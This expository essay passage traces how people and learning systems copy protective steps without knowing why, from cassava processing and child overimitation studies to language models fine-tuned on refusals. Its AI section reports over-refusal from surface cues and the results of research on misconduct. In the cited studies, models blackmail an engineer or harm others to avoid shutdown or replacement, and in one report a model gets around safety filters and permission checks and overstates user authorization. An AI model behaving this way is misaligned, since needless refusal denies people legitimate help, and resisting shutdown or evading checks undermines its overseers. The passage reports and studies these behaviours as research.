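People can also miss out on a custom's protection because they never adopted it. In Mexico and Central America, cooks traditionally boil maize with lime, an alkaline mineral, to make masa, the dough for tortillas. Henrich and Henrich note that the alkali releases niacin, a vitamin that the body can barely extract from plain boiled maize. In feeding experiments, rats could use about a third of the niacin in maize cooked without lime, but all of it in lime-treated tortillas.

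Europeans brought maize home from America without the lime treatment. Between 1750 and 1850 maize became the staple food of poor peasants in many areas around the Mediterranean, and pellagra became serious there. Pellagra is a chronic disease caused by a lack of niacin, and it flared up each spring among the poorest, who ate little meat, milk or eggs. Peasants in Mexico and Central America were just as poor and had lived on maize for thousands of years, but they generally escaped the disease, and the lime treatment was probably a crucial reason.

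The pellagra epidemic arose because people missed a protective step, not because a proxy failed. Treating maize with lime would have released its niacin in Italy just as it did in Mexico, so more faithful copying would have prevented much of the disease, even if nobody had understood why. A learner that has missed such a step needs a more complete record of what the demonstrator does. On Rapa, however, faithful copying of the Yasawan taboos would have steered people towards toxic parrotfish, because the taboos concern the wrong variable. Correcting that kind of error requires information that the demonstrator's behaviour does not contain.

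*Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* reports that cassava arrived in Africa about 400 years ago and that African farmers have since made remarkable cultural adaptations to it. But in some parts of the continent, people are still unfamiliar with the crop and its dangers. People in some places may therefore have received the plant with little knowledge of how to prepare it safely, but this is not true of Africa as a whole.

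The best-known result of poorly processed cassava is konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently stiffens and weakens the legs of a previously healthy person. *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa* lists seven countries where it occurs regularly, including Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Konzo affects people who eat little except insufficiently processed bitter cassava and who lack the sulphur-containing amino acids found in protein. The body needs sulphur to turn cyanide into less toxic substances, so the cyanide left in cassava can be dangerous for malnourished people at levels that well-fed people can tolerate.

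Slower damage is easier to miss. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes evidence that children in konzo areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have impaired cognition even if they do not have konzo. Families are unlikely to trace this impairment to how they prepare their food. Henrich had this kind of harm in mind when he argued that experience could not teach the Tukanoans to complete every step of cassava processing.

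People may also know the full process but be unable to carry it out. *Cassava, konzo, and neurotoxicity* (2017) notes that detoxification depends on traditional practices, time and available water. Konzo outbreaks are common during drought and food shortages, according to *Plant cyanogenic glycosides*. Hungry people have the strongest reasons to shorten the process at these times.

The physician Hans Rosling described an outbreak of cassava poisoning in Mozambique in 1981, in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay. After a terrible harvest, the government was buying processed cassava at record prices. Poor farmers sold all they had processed, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that the farmers were a different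 population and that the symptoms seemed to be acute, so people could plausibly have known why not to eat raw cassava. Rosling's account suggests that they did not know, because the rule had worked so well that nobody had seen what it prevented. Knowing the reason might have made the farmers keep some processed cassava, although extreme hunger can also make people take risks they understand.

The phrase "insufficiently processed" can therefore describe two problems. If a family with konzo shortened the usual process, the old method may still be adequate, and the family needs enough time, water and food to complete it. If the family followed the method in full, drought may have made the roots more toxic, or a diet poor in protein may have left the family less able to cope with the usual cyanide residue. The old method is then no longer enough, and someone has to measure the cyanide in the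 food to find out how much more processing it needs.

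## Laboratory experiments on copying when causes are hidden

In a laboratory, researchers can keep a demonstration the same and change only whether the learner can see what each step does. Many of these experiments use a puzzle box with a reward inside. An adult opens the box using some steps that help and some that do nothing, and the researchers count how often the learner copies the useless ones.

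### An opaque box and a clear one

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Their box had one hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a door. The demonstrator removed the bolt and pushed a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and used the stick to pull out the reward. The steps at the top achieved nothing, because a barrier inside kept the stick from reaching the reward.

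One box was opaque, so learners could not know about the barrier, and the other was identical but clear. In both, a black tube hid the reward so that learners could not aim for it. Each learner watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then repeated this with the other box. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

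| Learners | Which box came first | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Clear | 8% | 0% |
| Children | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Clear | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see inside. They probably understood what they saw. In separate tests where chance was 50%, the same animals typically chose a rake that could reach the food on 80% of trials, and chose correctly on 75% when a clear barrier blocked some of the food. The children copied the useless step about equally often with both boxes.

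The chimpanzees who started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the useless step when they moved to the opaque one. They applied what they had learned about the first box to the second, which worked because both had the same mechanism. If the opaque box had opened only after someone removed the bolt, the same reasoning would have failed.

The comparison between species has weaknesses. The groups were small, and the demonstrator was human, so only the children watched a member of their own species. In a pilot study, children said they thought the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten therefore had the demonstrator leave the room during the children's attempts, but the children still copied. The researchers suggest that the children saw the useless steps as intentional. In an earlier experiment, three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator had done it once and said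 "Oops".

### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, called this copying of unnecessary steps overimitation and tried to train 63 children aged three to five to avoid it. The experimenter opened familiar containers using a useful step and a useless one, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who spotted the useless step. He then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, again adding a useless step, and left the room.

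The training did not stop the copying. Across the three objects, the odds that a child would perform the useless step were 5, 22 and 147 times as high as for children who had seen no demonstration. Children who had done best in training copied as much as the others. Later, the experimenter said the study was over, pretended to be in a hurry, and asked each child to check whether the toys were back inside. Copying fell clearly for only one object, and even then it was about four times as common as without a demonstration. The experimenter warned another group to ignore anything "silly and extra", but they copied about as often as the first group.

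Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. Their best evidence comes from an object in two halves. The adult performed a useless step on one half and a useful step on the other. Children copied the useless step much more when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them, in which case the step could have mattered only by acting at a distance. This suggests that causal reasoning plays some part, but the test involved only 29 children (p = 0.04). The warning test had only about 15 children per object, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

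Other researchers put more weight on social motives. Over and Carpenter (2013) object that an automatic process might explain overimitation but not why children copy selectively at other times. According to the affiliation account, children copy to be like the demonstrator or to share an activity. According to the norm account, children think the extra step is part of the proper way to do the task, like a rule in a game. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) report results that fit the norm account better than affiliation or causal confusion.

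The evidence conflicts on how much the social setting affects copying. According to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, children copy less when the experimenter leaves the room or the demonstrator is another child, and may stop once the experiment is over. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of copying in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* proposes that people copy by default and that social motives also influence copying. In that study, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, and preferred the kind ones only after learning that the task had more than one solution.

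The explanations make different predictions about a step that protects against a hidden hazard, such as one that removes a slow poison from food. A child who thinks the food will not cook without the step may skip it one day, find that the food cooks anyway, and drop the step for good. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a strategy called "copy-all, refine later", in which people copy everything and then remove what experience shows to be unnecessary. People using this strategy would also drop the protective step, because the harm would appear too late for them to connect it to skipping the step. A child who copies to please others might keep the step only when others are present. A child who has learned the step as a norm would keep it even when alone, but would keep a useless step just as firmly.

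Copying also varies with age and culture. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, hiding the mechanism increased copying among six- and seven-year-olds but not among younger children, so the older children responded to an opaque box somewhat as the chimpanzees had. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, compared two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic and found that children of the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, copied far less than children of the Ngandu, who are farmers. But *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* describes studies in which San and Australian Aboriginal children copied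 as often as children in Brisbane.

Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, argue that differences in method make it hard to draw general conclusions from this research. Most studies use a puzzle box with a visible reward, and few, if any, use a task whose purpose the child cannot observe, as with a protective step. Researchers also often record only whether a child performed an action, so one tap and five taps get the same score. This would be a serious gap in a study of protective steps, since soaking cassava for an hour does not protect as well as soaking it for three days.

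### A wheel that improved along a chain of students

Puzzle-box experiments test what one learner copies from one demonstrator. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille studied what happens when learners follow one another in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and speeds.

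Two properties determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and uneven weights can shift its centre of mass so that it starts faster. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student in each chain to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5.

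In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next. Speeds rose about as much as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 an irrelevant one.

The theories did change what students tried. Those who read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, and then did better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. The theories therefore probably limited students' understanding by narrowing their experiments, so that they rarely saw evidence of what the theory left out. A robot with a rule against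 gratings has a similar problem, because it never collects data on what happens when it crosses one.

### Disputes over what the students understood

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and colleagues, who partly repeated the experiment in Lyon, criticise the original test of understanding. For each pair of wheels, students in Lille could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would average 3.3 out of 10, instead of 5 with only two answers. This should have lowered scores in every generation, so it does not fully explain why they failed to rise. But when the Lyon team used longer tests without that option, understanding did increase along the chains.

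Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheel speeds rose, as they had in Lille and Lyon. The written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories correlated with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were not related to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

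Better theories do not clearly prove better understanding, though, because everyone after the first person in a chain read the previous person's theory and could have repeated its best parts. The setting was also artificial. Participants chose the weights on a computer, and many did not notice at first that a real wheel was in front of them.

Even participants who understand little do not search at random. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who co-wrote the reply to Henrich about cassava, points out that the students in Lille avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours copying as the main source of improvement.

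Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, avoided having to measure understanding by including a condition with nothing to understand. In two experiments with 450 participants each, some people adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unlabelled sliders, not knowing that the sliders followed the wheel's physics. For a third group, the researchers assigned the wheel's payoffs to slider settings at random, so a good setting gave no clue about where to find a better one.

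Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups. Even with random payoffs, people could keep a lucky setting and pass it on. A learnable pattern added about 11 pence per attempt in the first experiment and 4 pence in the second, where the benefit came mainly in the first three generations. Watching the wheel roll gave no measurable advantage over moving sliders with the same pattern.

This is stronger evidence than the original test scores that a practice can improve without anyone understanding it. But the participants saw a payoff after every attempt, and when payoffs were random, the payoff they saw was their only guide. If some settings had slowly damaged the track without affecting the score, nothing would have led the chain of participants to avoid them.

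### When to copy a step and when to drop it

Horner and Whiten use "imitation" to mean reproducing a demonstrator's actions and "emulation" to mean reproducing only the results. A learner who does not know the purpose of a protective step will keep it when imitating but drop it as wasteful when emulating. Suppose a new worker sees a colleague open the door of a pump room and wait two minutes before going in. The wait lets gas escape, but neither worker knows that. A newcomer who copies everything will also wait, but one who infers that the goal is to reach the pump will walk straight in.

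A simple calculation shows which policy has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the step protected people where the colleague learned it, c the cost of the step, and H the average harm from leaving out a step that protects. Let q be the chance that conditions have since changed so that the step no longer works, and assume that this is independent of p. Copying always costs c, and it prevents an expected harm of p(1 − q)H. Copying is therefore better when

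p(1 − q)H > c

The table uses invented values of 2 for the cost of the step and 100 for the harm.

| Chance the step protected (p) | Chance conditions have changed (q) | Expected harm prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 | Copy |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | Copy |
| 10% | 90% | 1 | Drop the step |
| 1% | 0% | 1 | Drop the step |

If there is a 10% chance that the step protected people, copying it is better until the chance that conditions have changed reaches 80%. The formula is the same whether the change removed the danger or made the step useless against it, because waiting achieves nothing in either case. But in the second case the newcomer who waits still breathes the gas, so copying can be the better of the two policies and still be unsafe.

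A step can also become harmful, as the ban on paint did when it sent the robot through a gas-filled dip more often. If the step causes extra harm K after a change, copying is better only when p(1 − q)H > c + qK. With K at 10 and the other values as before, copying is better only when q is below 40%, instead of 80%.

In the puzzle-box experiments, researchers made the extra steps useless on purpose, so p was zero and copying could only waste time, but the children did not know that. With the values above, copying is worthwhile in unchanged conditions if the chance that a step protects is just over 2%. The chimpanzees' behavior roughly matched the formula, since they copied a step when they could not judge it and dropped it when they could see that it did nothing. But a clear box shows only whether a step helps to get the reward. In the pump room, a newcomer could see everything that happens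 and still wrongly conclude that the wait is pointless.

Inverse constraint learning falls between the two policies. Like emulation, it starts from a goal, but it in effect assumes that p is close to 1 whenever a demonstrator gives up time. In the pump room, it might infer the rule "never enter within two minutes of opening the door". If the ventilation later weakens and the gas takes ten minutes to clear, the rule will let the robot in too soon.

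The formula also assumes that the colleague waits every time. If the colleague waits only after smelling gas, a newcomer who waits equally often but on the wrong days gains much less protection. Matching the worker's crossing rate did not protect the robot for the same reason.

A worker who knows that the wait lets gas clear can wait longer when the fans fail and stop waiting if the gas supply is shut down for good. Knowing the reason would also have helped the apprentice arrow-maker imagined by O'Madagain and Tomasello.

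### Copying avoidance

A newcomer can see a demonstrator wait, but will notice a detour around a grating only if they know the route the demonstrator would otherwise take. Few laboratory studies test whether people learn from what a demonstrator avoids.

One of the closest experiments is reported in *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (Lindström and Olsson, 2015). According to ZME Science, participants watched a video of someone who always chose picture A over another picture. When a wrong choice could bring an electric shock, participants also chose A more than 95% of the time. When a right choice could bring a reward instead, they chose A only 60% of the time. When punishment was arbitrary, they chose A less than 70% of the time, so people relied less on copying when it did not protect them.

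People can also pass on avoidance that has no purpose. Karolinska Institutet (2015) reports that an arbitrary tradition of choosing picture A remained strong after five laboratory "generations". Someone who always chooses A never finds out whether the other picture is safe. By contrast, a child who skips an unnecessary step on a puzzle box can see at once that the box still opens.

The participants in these experiments knew that they might get a shock and only had to work out which picture to avoid. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* describes the standard method, in which the observer learns even more because a video shows the demonstrator suffering the unpleasant outcome after a particular cue. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, studied how avoidance spreads from a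 danger cue to others that look like it, as the Fijian taboo on moray eels may have spread to freshwater eels. None of these designs gives the demonstrator a reason for avoidance that the observer cannot perceive and then separates that reason from the visible cue.

Mistakes in these experiments also have far less serious consequences than mistakes in a kitchen or a factory. A child who makes a mistake with a puzzle box loses a few seconds or a sticker, and adults in a shock experiment can expect the researchers to keep them from serious harm. These studies therefore cannot show whether people would continue a laborious protective step for years, or whether they would abandon it when they were hungry, as the farmers in Mozambique did.

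## Language models trained on examples of refusal and caution

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn caution from demonstrations. Once a model can predict text, its developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For safety, many of these examples pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. The demonstrator is whoever wrote or approved the reply, and the model must use only the text of the request to work out when to decline.

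The person who wrote a refusal may have known something that the text leaves out. Suppose a chemical supplier trains a chatbot on its sales staff's old emails. The staff refused every order from companies on an internal list of customers that had had unexplained thefts, but never told the customers why. If most of those companies had asked for next-day delivery, the chatbot may learn to refuse rush orders. It would then refuse an honest company that needed fast delivery and sell to a company on the list that could wait.

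Unlike the factory robot, which had no variable for gas, the chatbot can process a sentence about theft, but it doesn't have that information about this customer. A refusal error is a case of a hidden hazard only if the deciding fact is missing from the input. If the fact is there and the model responds to something else, the error is causal confusion, as with the driving network that braked when it saw the brake light. Better training on the same kind of text can correct that error.

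### Needless refusals when the deciding fact is in the request

Most tests of needless refusal, including the older XSTest and OKTest, use requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a newer test set of 580 requests. Some of the harmful requests are safe ones with whatever made them safe removed or changed. A model that refuses the safe version has therefore overlooked something in the text. The paper also adds multi-turn conversations in which the model has to use the context.

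Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* how a language model can learn from safety training to treat harmless wording as a sign of harm. One of their training requests was for a way to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. They used a language model to remove the crime and keep everything else, which produced a request to open a cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". Before safety training, their Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of such harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 96% when the researchers reworded them so loosely that little more than the general aim remained. Giving ordinary harmless examples 80% of the weight in training reduced the first rate from 100% to 71% and the second from 96% to 45%.

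The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. A model trained on refusals and about 22,000 general examples refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, it refused only 1%. Like trips on which paint and gas do not coincide, these matched requests show the model that the shared wording is not the reason for refusing. However, the model still refused 59% of a harder set of harmless requests, and the share of harmful requests it answered in one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The method also requires the harmful and harmless requests to differ in their text, and at the chemical supplier the matching harmless email could be word for word the same as the refused one.

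In models that handle images as well as text, even the first word of a question can act as a proxy. *Safety Mirage* (2025) shows safety-trained models refusing harmless questions about pictures when the question starts with "What".

### Refusals with and without an explanation

The effect of adding a reason to each refusal depends on how developers do it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and varied only the replies. Some models were trained on a bare refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", others on an explanation of the danger, and others on both. The table gives results for two of the models. The two percentages for harmful requests come from separate test sets.

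| Reply in the safety examples | Llama: harmless requests answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 46% | 3%, 2% | 55% | 5%, 1% |
| Refusal, then reason | 40% | 2%, 2% | 52% | 1%, 0% |
| Reason, then refusal | 56% | 2%, 4% | 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2%, 6% | 76% | 4%, 6% |
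| Reason only, naming the requested act | 75% | 4%, 5% | 84% | 6%, 8% |

When the reason came after the refusal, both models answered slightly fewer harmless requests than with the refusal alone. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase leads models to rely on superficial cues. The order probably matters because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a model that has learned to open with "Sorry" is in effect committed to refusing before it writes any explanation.

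The most useful reasons named the specific act. For example, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" ties the caution to counterfeiting, while "this kind of behavior is illegal" could follow almost any request. Despite the gain, these models also answered a few more harmful requests. In every case, the request contained the fact that determined the right response, so the experiment shows how reasons help a model use information it already has.

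### Missed dangers

The opposite error can also come from a proxy. Developers use separate programs called guard models to check other models' replies for harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined two widely used training sets for guards. Among replies to harmful requests, refusal wording appeared almost exclusively in those labelled harmless. Guards trained on this data, and several officially released guards, could pass a harmful reply as harmless if it also contained refusal wording. The guard's input included the harmful content, so this is another case of a model failing to use information it had.

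Recent large models do much better on standard tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the developer interface, with no added instructions, the model refused none of the harmless requests and gave some help with 5.3% of the harmful ones. In Anthropic's chat application, which adds safety instructions, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and gave some help with 0.47% of the harmful ones.

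Without the added instructions, the model gave harmful help more often than its predecessor Claude Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. For example, it declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Nothing was hidden from the model there. Not all such replies are clearly errors, since many discouraged drug use and Anthropic grades this test strictly.

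The same document describes other mistakes that more closely resemble cases where the hazard is hidden. In longer conversations, the model sometimes helped before establishing why the user wanted help. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Whether a request about computer security is routine work or part of an attack can depend on who is asking and why, and often neither fact is in the conversation.

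Anthropic filters some of these cases by topic. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, had its requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry sent to an older model, according to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. But DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

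A test question doesn't show why someone is asking it, so the filter uses the topic as a proxy for intent. The filter's designers chose this proxy deliberately and can revise it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some harmless ones out of caution. The refusal rates of 0% and 0.34% come from tests without these filters, so they understate how often users are refused.

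Anthropic also vets some users outside the conversation, which provides information about them that training on the text of requests cannot. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, and only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it.

### Examples of good conduct compared with reasons for it

Several developers now train models on written principles as well as examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to identify the safety policies relevant to a request and reason about them before it replies. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that explains how they should behave and why.

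*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on examples of good conduct with and without reasons. The tests put a model in charge of a fictional task and gave it an unethical way to protect itself or its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the model explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

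In a third set of examples, which looked quite different from the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave carefully reasoned advice. This set was about a tenth the size of the first, but training on it reduced the rate to about 1%, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misconduct. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

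Training on close copies of the test carried over less well to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this, just as testing in the original factory hall does not show what a ban on paint does elsewhere.

These results suggest that giving reasons helps, but they do not show how much of the gain came from the reasons, because the better examples also differed from the plain ones in other ways. The instructions used to produce the better examples also encouraged honesty and deference to human decisions, and the rewriting step may have improved the advice in many other respects.

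In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about how an assistant should behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

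The cheese examples fitted both reasons equally well, just as the worker's detours fit both a rule about paint and a rule about gas. Stating the reason determined which rule the model applied to new cases. But both models had already learned in earlier training which products are cheap and which are American, so neither reason referred to anything hidden from them.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on an email agent that learns it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. This setting was unfamiliar to the agent because its training examples were simple conversations. The table shows how often two models misbehaved.

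| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, based on the first stage of deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen3, training on written reasoning caught up when given up to 80,000 examples, so part of the other method's advantage is that it needs fewer examples. Li and colleagues compared a document of five bare rules with two longer documents of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into many sub-rules. Both longer documents reduced misconduct. Explanations worked better than sub-rules against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

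### What a reason can do when the fact is missing

In the email tests, the model could read about its replacement and about the harm it could cause. The supplier's chatbot would be in a weaker position. Suppose its developers add the reason to its training: the company does not sell to customers with unexplained thefts. This would teach the chatbot that delivery speed is irrelevant, but it would still have to treat a listed company and an honest one identically if they sent identical emails.

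The reason does help the chatbot choose what to ask. In an invented example, 10% of the customers who write are on the list, and the chatbot asks every customer about thefts. All the unlisted companies truthfully say they have had none, and half the listed ones lie and say the same. Of the customers who deny any thefts, 5.3% are on the list, so asking the question removes about half the risk. Access to the list would remove all of it, if the list is accurate.

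Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in conversations than its predecessor did, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work on it. Such a question helps only to the extent that the answer is reliable, so it matters how readily a model accepts claims it cannot verify.

A developer can also supply the current rules or facts when the model is used. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that rules vary between applications and change over time, so training a fixed set into a model is inflexible. Its method gives the model short rules for the situation and has it reason about them before replying. With this method, the supplier's chatbot could follow a new sales policy without retraining, but the policy would still need to come with the list.

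### Agents and constraints nobody stated

An agent, a model that can take actions as well as write replies, can sometimes look up a fact that its instructions leave out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents do this by giving 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. A user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, expecting it to spare current projects and files with no backup. The agent could find out whether a backup existed, but the request didn't tell it to check.

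In one task, the user wanted to share a colleague's earphones, wearing one earpiece each. The phone's audio balance was set mostly to the right, so one listener would have heard little. In a recorded run, the agent read the audio settings, found the imbalance and corrected it.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, although it met 73% of the individual requirements on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on tasks with a risk of irreversible harm, at 50%. Letting the models reason for longer barely helped. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these scores do not measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. Newer models may do better.

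The researchers examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others that it could have discovered. The agent often acted on what it saw at the start without looking further. In other runs, it left out a related setting or changed one without checking whether the change should be temporary. The agent lacked the deciding fact at first but could have obtained it, so it failed by not checking. That failure is easier to correct than a hazard nobody has measured. The agents had no way to ask the user, so the study cannot show how often they would have asked.

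Agents can also bypass barriers. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. The newcomer who walks straight into the pump room makes a similar mistake if they see the wait as an obstacle to the job.

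### An experiment with a hidden reason

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reason that shaped the examples but was missing from the learner's input. In the refusal experiments, the request contained the deciding fact. The experiments with stated reasons tested models on facts that were in their input or that they had already learned. A direct test could use the chemical supplier example with fictional customers, so that a model could not have learned who is on the list from earlier training.

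The researchers would write several thousand order emails, half of them from listed customers. They would refuse every order from a listed customer and accept the rest. In the training emails, 95% of listed customers and 5% of the others would ask for next-day delivery. The researchers would then fine-tune four copies of the same model. Two would see each customer's status in the email and two would not, and one copy in each pair would also learn the reason for the refusals. In the final test, the researchers would swap the two groups' rates of next-day delivery requests.

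The best strategy for a copy given neither the status nor the reason would be to refuse rush orders. It would be right 95% of the time on emails like those in training and 5% of the time after the swap. The copy given only the reason might stop relying on delivery speed, but it would then have to guess and would be right half the time. Both copies given the status could in principle be right every time. If the one without the reason still refused rush orders after the swap, it would have failed to use information it was given, as the models in the refusal tests did.

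A fifth copy could learn the reason and be able to look up the list or ask the customer. The researchers would record how often it checked before replying, and count wrongly refused and wrongly accepted orders separately. If the copy that knew only the reason scored well above 50% after the swap, the researchers would need to search the emails for another clue to the customer's status.
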